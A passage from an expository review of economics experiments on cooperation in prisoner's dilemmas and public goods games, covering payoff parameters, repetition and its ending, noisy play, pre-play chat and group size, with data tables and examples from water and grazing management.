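| 4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
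| 5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

In the first of these experiments, 162 students and 160 Mechanical Turk workers each played all eight games online, in random order. They chose between options labelled A and B, estimated how likely the other person was to choose A, and saw no results until the end, when the software picked one game to pay. About two thirds of the students changed their choice at least once. A quarter always defected and 8% always cooperated, so varying the payoffs within these ranges did not change the choices of a third of them.

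The next table gives the regression coefficients, which are effects per full unit of each index. The figures in brackets are the effects, in percentage points, of moving from the low to the high value.

| Participants | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all eight games | −0.094 (−3.3) | −0.408 (−8.5) | 0.245 (+9.8) |
| Mechanical Turk, all eight games | −0.073 (−2.6) | −0.506 (−10.5) | 0.145 (+5.8) |
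| Mechanical Turk, one game each | −0.012 (−0.4) | −0.032 (−0.7) | 0.179 (+7.2) |

Among people who played all eight games, TEMPT and EFF both had significant effects and RISK did not. In the students' results, TEMPT had the larger effect per unit and EFF had the larger effect over the tested range. The difference over that range was only 1.3 points, and each effect has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is safer to treat the two effects as equal there.

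The evidence on RISK is stronger here than in the reanalysis. In all four samples, including the laboratory one, the confidence interval for the RISK coefficient excludes Mengel's −0.255. Risk may still have some effect in games that meet both conditions, but probably a much smaller one than she estimated. But none of the eight games has a RISK below 0.55, so the evidence on very safe cooperation comes from the 62 students in the laboratory.

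The measure of risk also matters. In the laboratory games, cooperation had no correlation with RISK, but it had a strong negative correlation (−0.75, after leaving out two games with extreme values) with the normalised loss ℓ, which divides P − S by R − P instead of by P. A small gain from mutual cooperation makes ℓ large even when a lone cooperator loses little, so ℓ partly reflects the effect of EFF. An analyst who used only ℓ might have concluded that people were afraid of exploitation.

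### Eight games each or one

In a within-subjects design, the same people play every game. This requires far fewer participants because each person's choices are compared with their own choices in other games, so differences between generous and selfish people cancel out. But participants who see eight payoff matrices in a row may notice the changes more, or guess that the experimenter wants them to react. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one game and has nothing to compare it with.

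In their last experiment, Gächter and colleagues gave each of 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers one game chosen at random from the eight. The effect of EFF was about as large as before, but the effect of TEMPT almost vanished. Low statistical power can't easily explain this, because the TEMPT coefficient fell from −0.506 to −0.032 between the two Mechanical Turk samples, and that drop is nearly three times its standard error.

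Gächter and colleagues conjecture that contrast made temptation salient. A T of 800 stands out to somebody who has just seen a T of 600, and it may draw attention to their own interest. But the two groups of workers also differed in education, income, politics and average age (38 for those who played one game, 34 for those who played all eight). Nearly a quarter of those recruited to play all eight games dropped out. The exchange rate also differed, at 100 tokens to the dollar for workers who played all eight games and 250 for those who played one.

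The workers who saw only one game may also have paid less attention to it. When the cooperative option was labeled B instead of A, their cooperation fell by 31 percentage points, more than four times the effect of EFF over its tested range. The label made no significant difference to people who played all eight games. Many workers apparently expected the other person to pick A whatever the payoffs. If some of them also chose A without thinking, that would weaken the measured effect of every payoff, but it wouldn't explain why the effect of TEMPT disappeared and the effect of EFF didn't.

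Which design is more relevant depends on the policy. People living through a reform are like participants who see several games, because they can compare the new rules with the old ones. A cut in the gain from shirking may therefore influence them at first. Newcomers who have known only the new rules are more like the workers who saw one game.

This last experiment is the main reason the researchers' conclusion changed between versions of the paper. Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, concluded that curbing temptation was the most important way to improve cooperation. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, still emphasised temptation over risk, but all their participants had played several games. In 2024, after adding the single-game results, they named efficiency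 the most robust influence. Temptation still had the largest coefficient among people who played eight games, but its effect appeared only in that design, so the researchers gave more weight to efficiency, which had an effect in both.

### Efficiency and temptation together

The average effect of EFF in the single-game experiment combines a large effect at low TEMPT with little or no effect at high TEMPT. When TEMPT was low, the higher EFF raised cooperation by 14 percentage points, both at low RISK (47% to 61%) and at high RISK (50% to 64%). When TEMPT was high, it raised cooperation by three points at low RISK and did not raise it at high RISK.

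The near-zero average effect of TEMPT also combines opposite effects. Raising TEMPT lowered cooperation by about six points in the games with high EFF and raised it by about six in those with low EFF. A rough calculation from the cooperation rates suggests that these two effects differ by two and a half standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Among the Mechanical Turk workers who played all eight games, temptation likewise lowered cooperation more when EFF was high. The students showed no such interaction.

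If the pattern holds, a designer who increases the gain from cooperation but leaves a strong temptation to defect may raise cooperation very little. A ranking by average effect, with EFF first and TEMPT last, would not show this.

### Why the gain from cooperating might matter

Several motives could make people respond to EFF. Some people will give up money to increase the total that everyone earns. Others dislike unequal outcomes, which makes mutual cooperation more attractive than exploiting somebody. Gächter and colleagues think RISK has little influence because it matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway.

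Hashidate models the simplest of these motives, altruism. Each player values the other's earnings at a fraction α of their own, and believes that the other will cooperate with probability q. The player cooperates if α is at least

[(1 − q)(P − S) + q(T − R)] / [(1 − q)(T − P) + q(R − S)].

The numerator is the average payoff a player loses by cooperating, and the denominator is the average payoff the other player gains. In the example matrix, with q at one half, these are 205 and 505, so α has to be at least 0.41. Raising R or lowering P by 60 reduces this minimum to 0.33, while lowering T or raising S by 60 reduces it only to 0.37.

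Raising R works better because it both reduces what a player gives up by cooperating and increases what the other player gets from it. Raising S also reduces what a player gives up, but it means a defector does less harm to a cooperator, so an altruist has less reason not to defect. In the example matrix, raising S makes a player less willing to cooperate if they think the chance that the other will cooperate is above about two thirds. This would be one reason to expect insurance against exploitation to have little effect on average.

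Altruism can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the model, a player in the example matrix needs more altruism to cooperate if they expect cooperation (0.73 if certain of it) than if they expect defection (0.18). But across the eight games, people who expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate. When people's estimate of the likelihood of cooperation was ten points higher, their own cooperation rate was four to six points higher. Many people seem willing to cooperate if others do. Some of the correlation may also arise because people guess what others will do from what they would do themselves.

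### How the experimenters raised EFF

Gächter and colleagues advise anyone who can set the payoffs to increase the benefits of mutual cooperation relative to mutual defection. One can do that by making mutual cooperation more rewarding or by making mutual defection worse. Their experiment raised EFF only in the second way, since R was the same in all eight games. The games with high EFF had a lower P, and a lower S to keep RISK constant, so any given pair of choices earned players the same or less than in the games with low EFF.

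More cooperation did not always make up for this. Cooperation among the workers who played one game rose from 47% in game 5 to 61% in game 1. But if people with those cooperation rates were paired at random, their average earnings would fall from 417 tokens to 381, because the pairs who still failed to cooperate would lose so much. The laboratory students responded more strongly when P fell from £8 to £0.20, and by the same calculation their average earnings would rise from about £7.60 to £8.50.

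A water committee could in principle raise EFF by letting the supply fail completely whenever households neglect it, but that would risk their welfare. Increasing the households' benefit from joint upkeep is safer, if the committee can afford it. Charness and colleagues made this kind of change when they raised R, which also reduces the temptation to defect.

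## Experiments on repetition, its length and its ending

Neighbours who share a water system rarely know when they will stop dealing with one another. Experimenters reproduce that uncertainty in a session of an hour or two by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. Players know the probability of continuing, δ, and keep the points from every round. The incentives are the same as in an endless game where each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, provided that players value a gamble at its average payoff.

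This method, called random termination, dates from a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and J. Keith Murnighan. Reinhard Selten and colleagues later objected that participants know a session can't go on forever, so backward induction might still apply. Dal Bó and Fréchette think this matters little in practice, since cooperation does not drop as sessions near their end. People also understand the odds fairly well. In one experiment, participants expected an average of 1.96 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, where the correct values are 2 and 4.

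Randomly drawn supergame lengths add some noise to cooperation rates. People are about six percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a supergame if the previous one lasted 15 rounds rather than five, even though they have a new partner. Some experimenters therefore draw the lengths in advance and use the same ones in every session, as in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), where people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an AI opponent.

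Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel compared random termination with three alternatives. In one, players complete a fixed number of rounds with shrinking payoffs, after which the game ends at random. Under all four methods, people cooperated more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium than when they did not. But the difference was largest under ordinary random termination, so the measured effect of a payoff change depends partly on how the experimenter ends the game.

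### One supergame or many

In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, 19% of people cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.105, 30% at δ = 0.5 and 36% at δ = 0.895. In a 1983 follow-up, the figures were 18%, 37% and 29%. Roth later called the results equivocal.

Both experiments had flaws that could have hidden a larger effect. Participants played against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy, and played only one supergame at each value of δ. The reward was a prize for the best player, so one player's gain was another's loss.

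Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, paired participants and paid them in proportion to their points. Participants played up to ten supergames under the same rules, each with a new partner. They cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% of the time at δ = 0.75.

Dal Bó also used two payoff matrices that separate the theoretical criteria unusually well. T was 100 and S was 10 in both. R and P were 65 and 35 in one matrix, and 75 and 45 in the other. The K-index is one third in both, and cooperation becomes risk dominant at the same δ, 0.67. But the equilibrium thresholds are 0.54 and 0.45, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the matrix with the higher R. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes in that matrix, compared with less than 3% in the other. An analyst who had only the K-index would have predicted no difference.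 Still, 19% is not much cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette say that the result needs more replication.

Long series of supergames have since become common. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, each person played between 23 and 77. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reuses their payoffs with 394 students, who each played 25 supergames.

### The pooled data

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette covers 157,170 choices in 32 treatments (combinations of δ, g and ℓ). Half the treatments come from experiments that one or both of them ran, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data. They estimated how much people would cooperate in the first round after different amounts of practice, given Roth and Murnighan's payoffs (g and ℓ both 0.5). The lower half of the table gives the effect of increasing each parameter by one unit, where 0.10 means ten percentage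 points.

| | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation at δ = 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted cooperation at δ = 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| Predicted cooperation at δ = 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |
| Effect of δ | +0.17 | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| Effect of g | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Effect of ℓ | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

In the first supergame, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds only 13 points, slightly less than the 17 that Roth and Murnighan observed. By the fifteenth it adds 61. Roth and Murnighan's weak result was therefore probably due largely to their participants' lack of practice. The figures for the fifteenth supergame are less certain because fewer than half of the participants played that many, but the trend is already clear by the seventh.

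Practice also changes the ranking of the parameters. Over the ranges tested, g had a slightly larger effect than δ in the first supergame. By the seventh, the effect was about 45 points for δ and 30 for g. For the loss ℓ, it was about 29, excluding one treatment with an extreme ℓ of 8. A designer who relied on people's first reactions would underestimate the value of longer relationships relative to smaller temptations.

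### Why an equilibrium is not enough

The next table compares first-round cooperation in treatments that do and do not meet each theoretical condition.

| Treatments in which cooperation is | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

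Most of the change in cooperation comes from people learning to defect in games where cooperation is not an equilibrium. Where it is an equilibrium, average cooperation barely changes, but that average covers very different games. In one treatment, with δ = 0.875 and g and ℓ both equal to 1/3, 86% of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame. In another, with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, cooperation was very low. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both, but SizeBAD, the probability of meeting a conditional cooperator above which cooperating earns more than defecting, is 0.05 in the first and 0.80 in the second.

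Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation either. With δ at 0.875, g at 0.5 and ℓ at 3.5, cooperation is risk dominant (SizeBAD is 0.35), but only about a third of people cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where it is very robust to strategic uncertainty, so that it is the better choice even for someone who expects most others to defect.

The way people learn helps explain this. Someone whose last partner opened with cooperation is about 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next supergame. If half of a group cooperates at first and SizeBAD is 0.80, the cooperators earn less than the defectors, and as some of them stop cooperating, the rest meet even fewer cooperators. With the same start but a SizeBAD of 0.05, defectors earn less and have a reason to switch. When people's initial beliefs are close to SizeBAD, a few chance encounters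 could push one group toward cooperation and an otherwise identical group toward defection.

The pooled data can't show which measure of robustness is best, because SizeBAD and the margin by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold are strongly correlated across the treatments (−0.92). But the two measures can rank payoff changes differently, as they did for cutting T and raising S in the example matrix. To settle the question, experimenters would have to choose parameters for which the measures give different rankings.

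The survey also gives a reason not to apply the rankings from one-shot games to repeated ones. Anna Dreber and colleagues measured generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. Generous people cooperated more than others in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium, but not in those where it was. Most players said they cooperated to earn the most points in the long run. Raising the gain from mutual cooperation may work in a single round by appealing to altruism. A payoff change that works this way could therefore have a different effect among people who expect to meet again.

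### When everybody knows the last round

Backward induction predicts defection throughout any game with a known last round. Earlier experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn to behave this way. Selten and Rolf Stoecker saw cooperation end sooner as players gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller saw it last longer. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why the results differed.

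In the new experiment, students at New York University played up to 30 supergames of either four or eight rounds. R was 51 and P was 39 throughout. In the difficult game T was 87 and S was 5, and in the easy game T was 63 and S was 22. For games with a known number of rounds, H, SizeBAD is ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g). The table shows cooperation in supergames 1 to 15 ("early") and 16 to 30 ("late").

| Game | Rounds | SizeBAD | First round, early | First round, late | Last round, late | All rounds, late |
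|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% | 33% |
| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% | 21% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% | 55% |

Payoffs and length clearly matter, contrary to the prediction, and they reinforce each other. In the late averages over all rounds, doubling the length of the difficult game added 24 points, and switching the four-round game to the easy payoffs added 12. Making both changes added 46, ten more than the separate effects combined.

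Longer games seem to increase cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from mutual cooperation, while a conditional cooperator can still be exploited only once. Another popular explanation is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs that gave the eight-round difficult game and the four-round easy game the same SizeBAD. If the extra steps of reasoning mattered, there should have been more first-round cooperation in the longer game. The rates did not differ significantly, although the longer game was ahead by 12 points in the late supergames. With only three sessions of each kind, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

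Last-round cooperation fell almost to zero in all four treatments. The players gradually adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the other player does, up to a chosen round, and then defects. The share of play fitting such a strategy rose from 60% in the first supergame to 85% in the last. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so cooperation breaks down earlier over time. In the eight-round easy game, the most common round for this breakdown moved one round earlier with every ten supergames.

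This also explains the conflicting results. Beginners often defect early and then try to restore cooperation. As they learn to use threshold strategies, cooperation rises in the early rounds, even as it unravels from the last round backwards. Which change is larger depends on the payoffs, the number of rounds and how many supergames the subjects play.

Unravelling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 supergames. In the eight-round easy game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a very long time, though it was still declining at the end. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the simulated players from the eight-round easy game faced the difficult payoffs instead, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 supergames, so the payoffs explain much of the difference in speed. If herders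 behaved like these students, ten-season grazing permits with favourable payoffs could work well for most of their term, but cooperation would break down in the last seasons.

### Fixed and random endings of equal length

A permit that lasts exactly ten seasons and one with a 90% chance of renewal after each season have the same expected length. They also have the same SizeBAD, because H − 1 in the formula for known endings and δ/(1 − δ) in the formula for random endings both equal 9. By that measure, people should be equally willing to start cooperating under either permit, but according to backward induction, only the renewable permit can sustain cooperation.

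Dal Bó compared random endings with known ones by running supergames of fixed length that matched the expected length of his random ones. People cooperated more under random endings, even in the first round. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as little as in one-shot games. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found a similar advantage for random endings in trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes the other will return some. This advantage appeared only after long practice, in the last ten of 50 supergames.

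Other researchers found no advantage to random endings. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace saw no difference in average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but their participants played just one supergame. Dal Bó and Fréchette make the same criticism of a public goods experiment by Tan and Wei. Lack of practice is a reasonable explanation for both results, since unravelling takes many supergames to develop. It explains less well the public goods experiment of Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues, whose participants played repeatedly with new partners. Their contributions were no higher under random endings, though they fell more steeply between the first and last rounds when the ending was fixed.

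The evidence that an uncertain ending increases cooperation is therefore strongest for experienced pairs playing the prisoner's dilemma. For larger groups, such as a village sharing a well, there is little evidence, and some of it is negative.

### Errors in what players do

In the experiments described so far, players always saw exactly what their partners chose. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had the software reverse each choice with some probability, one in eight in most treatments. Both players saw the resulting moves but not what the other had intended. At that error rate, at least one of the two moves is reversed in 23% of rounds. Two players using grim trigger would on average meet their first accidental defection in about the fourth round, and would never choose to cooperate again.

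Even so, people cooperated at least as much as the pooled estimates predict for the same payoffs without errors. They coped by changing strategy. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's figures, 47% of play without errors followed tit-for-tat or more complex strategies that start by cooperating, most of which overlook a first defection or return to cooperation after a punishment. With errors, the share was 74%. Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones where cooperation was an equilibrium. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

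These results make SizeBAD harder to use, because it assumes that cooperators play grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette did not calculate it for games with errors because so many people use other strategies in those games.

Some forms of uncertainty harm cooperation more than others. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette showed players only a noisy number that depended on both choices, and cooperation fell as the noise increased. Embrey, Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti told partners only whether their joint project had succeeded. Many people cooperated at first, but mutual cooperation was much rarer by the last round. Household meters that sometimes misread may be a smaller problem for the water committee than a single meter for the whole village.

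### Playing against a known strategy

If strategic uncertainty holds cooperation back, removing it should make people respond more strongly to δ. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this by replacing the partner with a computer. They told 100 students and 149 Mechanical Turk workers that the computer would play grim trigger, and displayed its next move before each choice. The payoffs put the equilibrium threshold at 0.5, so participants would earn the most on average by cooperating in every round when δ was above 0.5 and defecting in every round when it was below. Each participant played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ.

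First-round cooperation rose from 10% to 76% among the students and from 26% to 74% among the workers as δ increased from 0.1 to 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the pooled data that it would rise from 16% to 63% in experienced human pairs. The students' increase was about 20 points larger than that, which fits the theory, but the workers' was about the same. Some of the students' increase may also be due to the design, because they saw all six values of δ, whereas each person in the pooled data saw only one. Seeing several values can make people pay more attention to a parameter, as seems to have happened with temptation in one-shot games.

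Only 2% of the students and 1% of the workers made the best choice every time. About a quarter of each group defected at δ = 0.7, although the computer was certain to reward cooperation. More than half cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them points. Doubts about the other player can't explain these choices, and generosity is unlikely to explain why some workers cooperated with a computer at δ = 0.1. Inattention or confusion may also explain some of the cooperation that other researchers have measured among Mechanical Turk workers in one-shot games.

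Some participants cooperated for a few rounds and then defected in the round they guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing. It is a mistake, because the chance of another round never changes. But it became more common with practice, rising from 10% to 14% of supergames among the students and from 8% to 12% among the workers. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did it more. A random ending does not entirely remove the temptation to defect in the last round. In human pairs, researchers could easily mistake end-timing for a loss of trust.

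### Talking before the first round

Conversation is a more practical way to reduce uncertainty about a partner. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) compared play with and without chat at each of two values of S, the payoff for cooperating alone. At the University of Potsdam, 132 students played five supergames at δ = 0.75, with T at 100, R at 90 and P at 80. S was either 70 or 0, so ℓ was either 1 or 8. In the treatments with chat, each supergame began with 60 seconds of free conversation. In the first and last supergames, the students estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate.

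| Treatment | SizeBAD | Estimate, first supergame | Estimate, last supergame | First-round cooperation, first supergame | First-round cooperation, last supergame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, S = 70 | 0.33 | 82% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Chat, S = 0 | 0.80 | 85% | 69% | 87% | 70% |
| No chat, S = 70 | 0.33 | 55% | 41% | 53% | 53% |
| No chat, S = 0 | 0.80 | 35% | 16% | 36% | 19% |

Across all five supergames, chat raised first-round cooperation by 46 points when S was 70 and by 56 points when S was 0. Raising S from 0 to 70 increased it by 29 points without chat and 19 points with chat. One minute of chat therefore raised first-round cooperation more than moving S across most of its possible range in this game.

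S, the payoff to a lone cooperator, still mattered when students could chat. It made no significant difference in the first supergame with chat, but by the last, everyone cooperated when S was 70 and only 70% did when it was 0. Students who could chat with S at 0 initially expected 85% cooperation on average, just above the 80% needed for cooperating to pay. By the end they expected 69%, perhaps because some of them had trusted a promise and lost heavily.

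In theory, raising S should have less effect on people who trust each other. The averages over five supergames are consistent with this, but in the last supergame the effect of S was nearly the same without chat (34 points) as with it (30 points). Since cooperation had already reached 100% in one of the treatments, the experiment can't show how much more a higher S might have achieved there.

The effect of communication also depends on the other parameters. Andres cites an experiment in which the benefit of communication disappeared when Vespa and colleagues changed the discount rate so that defection became the only equilibrium. If a water committee's households gain more from shirking than they could lose from their neighbours' retaliation, a meeting at the start of the season may do little unless the committee also changes the payoffs.

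## Experiments on group size, communication and sanctions

Most shared resources have more than two users, and adding people changes a dilemma in several ways at once. Each person may get back less of what they contribute, the group may have more to gain if everyone contributes, and more people could defect. A player in a pair can punish a defector by defecting in turn, but in a larger group this also hurts the cooperators. Experimenters therefore often give groups a separate way to punish free riders.

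### Group size and the return on contributions

In 1965 Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to fail where small ones can succeed, because members gain less from the common good relative to what they contribute. In a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) likewise falls as the group grows, so a drop in contributions could be due to the lower return rather than the larger group.

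Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) separated the effect of group size from that of the marginal per capita return (MPCR) by holding the MPCR constant in groups of up to 100 people. Contributions rose slowly with group size, contrary to Olson's argument. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) reviews later results, which conflict. Diederich and colleagues divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and also found that larger groups cooperated more. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton compared groups of four and eight and found that the larger groups contributed more when the MPCR was low but less when it was high. Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments found a positive effect of group size that was significant only at the 10% level.

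With a constant MPCR, however, full cooperation becomes more valuable as the group grows. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) compared two games that differ in this respect. In both, Mechanical Turk workers received ten cents and played once. In the public goods game, each worker got back half of everything the group contributed. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, a worker could give up the ten cents to create 30 cents, which the other members shared equally. If everyone did so, each ended with 30 cents regardless of group size.

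| Game | Players | Each earns if nobody cooperates | Each earns if all cooperate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 10 cents | 20 cents | 39% |
| Public goods | 40 | 10 cents | 200 cents | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 26% |

(For the public goods game, the last column gives the average share of the ten cents that people contributed.)

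The larger group cooperated more in the first game and less in the second. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that size alone reduces cooperation, and that a larger group can cooperate more only if its size also makes cooperation more valuable or less costly. The evidence for the negative effect is weaker than the evidence for the positive one, because with about 75 workers in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 30 points.

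Different motives could produce the two results. In the public goods game, giving up ten cents brings the others a total of 15 cents in a group of four, but $1.95 in a group of forty. Someone who cares about the group's total earnings therefore has more reason to contribute in the larger group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the others always receive a total of 30 cents, so group size should not affect that person's cooperation. If people instead dislike unequal outcomes, they should cooperate less in large prisoner's dilemmas, but group size should not affect their contributions in the public goods game. A model that combines both motives correctly predicts the direction of both effects. Capraro's model also does so, without adjustable parameters, but it predicts no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma group of eleven and no contributions in the public goods group of four.

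Real common goods often stop improving once enough people contribute. A water system may need ten households to maintain it and gain nothing from an eleventh. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) reports a game of this kind, played by 1,195 recruited workers in groups of 3 to 100. Each contribution cost ten cents, and each of the first ten gave every member five cents. Further contributions added nothing. Cooperation was about 22 points higher in groups of 15 than in groups of three, and about 15 points lower in groups of 100 than in groups of 15.

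It makes sense that cooperation declines in large groups, because contributions after the tenth cost money and add no benefit. The statistical evidence is less convincing, because Capraro and Barcelo split the data at a group size of 15, where cooperation peaked, and even random data tend to rise before their highest point and fall after it. When they fitted a single curve to all the group sizes, neither of its terms was significant.

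The two experiments don't show how fast the benefit has to grow with the group to stop cooperation from falling, which is the question that matters most to a designer. Since somebody has to pay for that benefit, Capraro and Barcelo suggest looking for the smallest increase that works.

### Adding players to a repeated game

When people interact repeatedly, group size can matter even if the payoffs stay the same. Players who follow grim trigger stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects, so someone deciding whether to start cooperating has to consider the chance that all the others will cooperate too. If each of the others cooperates independently with probability 0.8, that chance is 0.8 in a pair, 0.51 in a group of four and 0.17 in a group of nine.

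Martinez-Martinez and Normann designed an experiment to isolate the effect of group size. They kept four payoffs constant across all group sizes: what everyone earns if all cooperate or all defect, and what a lone defector or a lone cooperator earns. Other payoffs depended on the proportion of the other players who cooperated. The equilibrium threshold, g/(1 + g), was therefore the same for every group size. Participants played 21 supergames in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Each supergame lasted a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment.

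Cooperation averaged 57% in pairs and fell with every increase in group size, to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation and improved with practice, while groups of four or more rarely reached it and did not improve.

Two other sets of payoffs allow group size to be compared with temptation and risk. In the basic version, T was 18, R was 14, P was 10 and S was 6. Raising T to 22 reduced cooperation by 12 points on average, and cutting S to 2 reduced it by nine. Each extra player reduced it by about five, so adding two or three players had roughly the same effect as either change in payoffs. Group size mattered less under the two harsher sets of payoffs, probably because there was less cooperation left to lose.

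Martinez-Martinez and Normann also extend SizeBAD, the minimum probability of meeting a conditional cooperator that makes cooperation worthwhile, to larger groups. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, the interval at which the software recorded choices, SizeBAD under the basic payoffs is 0.002 for two players, 0.12 for four and 0.45 for nine. The values correctly rise with group size, but 0.12 looks too low for four-player groups, which almost never reached full cooperation. This may be partly because nobody reacts in a tenth of a second. With one-second rounds, the values would be 0.02, 0.26 and 0.60.

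In half of the sessions, players could also choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. They cooperated far less than the players who had only two options, even though the intermediate levels might have allowed them to build trust in small steps. A committee that replaces a fixed day of work with "whatever you can manage" may also get less cooperation.

Vespa and colleagues used a stricter game, in which a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if every one of them cooperates. Everyone earns $20 a round if all cooperate and $11 if all defect. Cooperating always costs the player the same amount, either $9 or $1, whatever the others do. If x is this cost divided by R − P, here $9, then

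SizeBAD = (x(1 − δ)/δ)^(1/(N − 1)).

This assumes that players judge each of the others independently. If they instead expected everyone else to behave alike, the number of players would make no difference. Vespa and colleagues set δ at 0.75 and chose the costs and group sizes so that adding players exactly offset the lower cost of cooperating. At the University of Pittsburgh, 252 students played 20 supergames each. The table gives their cooperation rates in the last five supergames.

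| Players | Cost of cooperating | SizeBAD | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

At a given cost, larger groups cooperated much less, so people did not expect the others to behave alike. SizeBAD also predicts that going from two players to four cancels out a cut in the cost from $9 to $1. In later rounds it nearly did, with cooperation at 45% in one game and 41% in the other. A designer could use this kind of trade-off between parameters as a rough guide. It fails for first-round cooperation, which was 29 points higher in the $1 game, and for groups of four and ten with the same SizeBAD of 0.69.

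The effect of a change in group size can take time to appear. In some sessions, Vespa and colleagues switched the group size after ten supergames while keeping the cost at $9. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% and stayed there. When groups grew from two to four, it was still 60% in the first supergame after the change but had fallen to 17% by the tenth. Someone who merged two small irrigation associations and checked on them after one season might therefore miss a later decline in cooperation.

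Vespa and colleagues found that groups in which only some members had to cooperate succeeded less often than pairs in which both did. In groups of four, two cooperators were enough to give everybody the benefit, and this happened in 26% of rounds. Pairs in which both had to cooperate got the benefit in 36%. With four players, people had to guess who else would cooperate, and each could hope that two others would cooperate instead. By the same reasoning, a rule that any two of four households must clean the canal may work less well than one that names the two.

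### Letting groups talk

The hardest case in the table above is the group of four at a cost of $9, where cooperation almost vanished. Vespa and colleagues ran this game for ten supergames, then let the players exchange messages freely before each new one. In the last five supergames, 99% cooperated in the first round and 81% in later rounds, compared with 4% and 1% without messages. No change to payoffs or group size in these experiments had nearly as large an effect.

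They then repeated the experiment with δ at 0.5, where the future gain from cooperating exactly equals the immediate loss. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but only if players are completely certain that the others will cooperate. When players could send messages, 30% cooperated in the first round and 4% in later rounds. Messages seem to have worked in the earlier experiment by helping players trust one another when trust could benefit them. If they had worked mainly by making players kinder, they should have helped here too. The experiment doesn't show how messages built trust. Players may have revealed their intentions or come to feel less like strangers.

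Vespa and colleagues describe their players as firms that might collude to keep prices high. The same numbers give a competition authority a reason to forbid such meetings.

### Paying to punish a free rider

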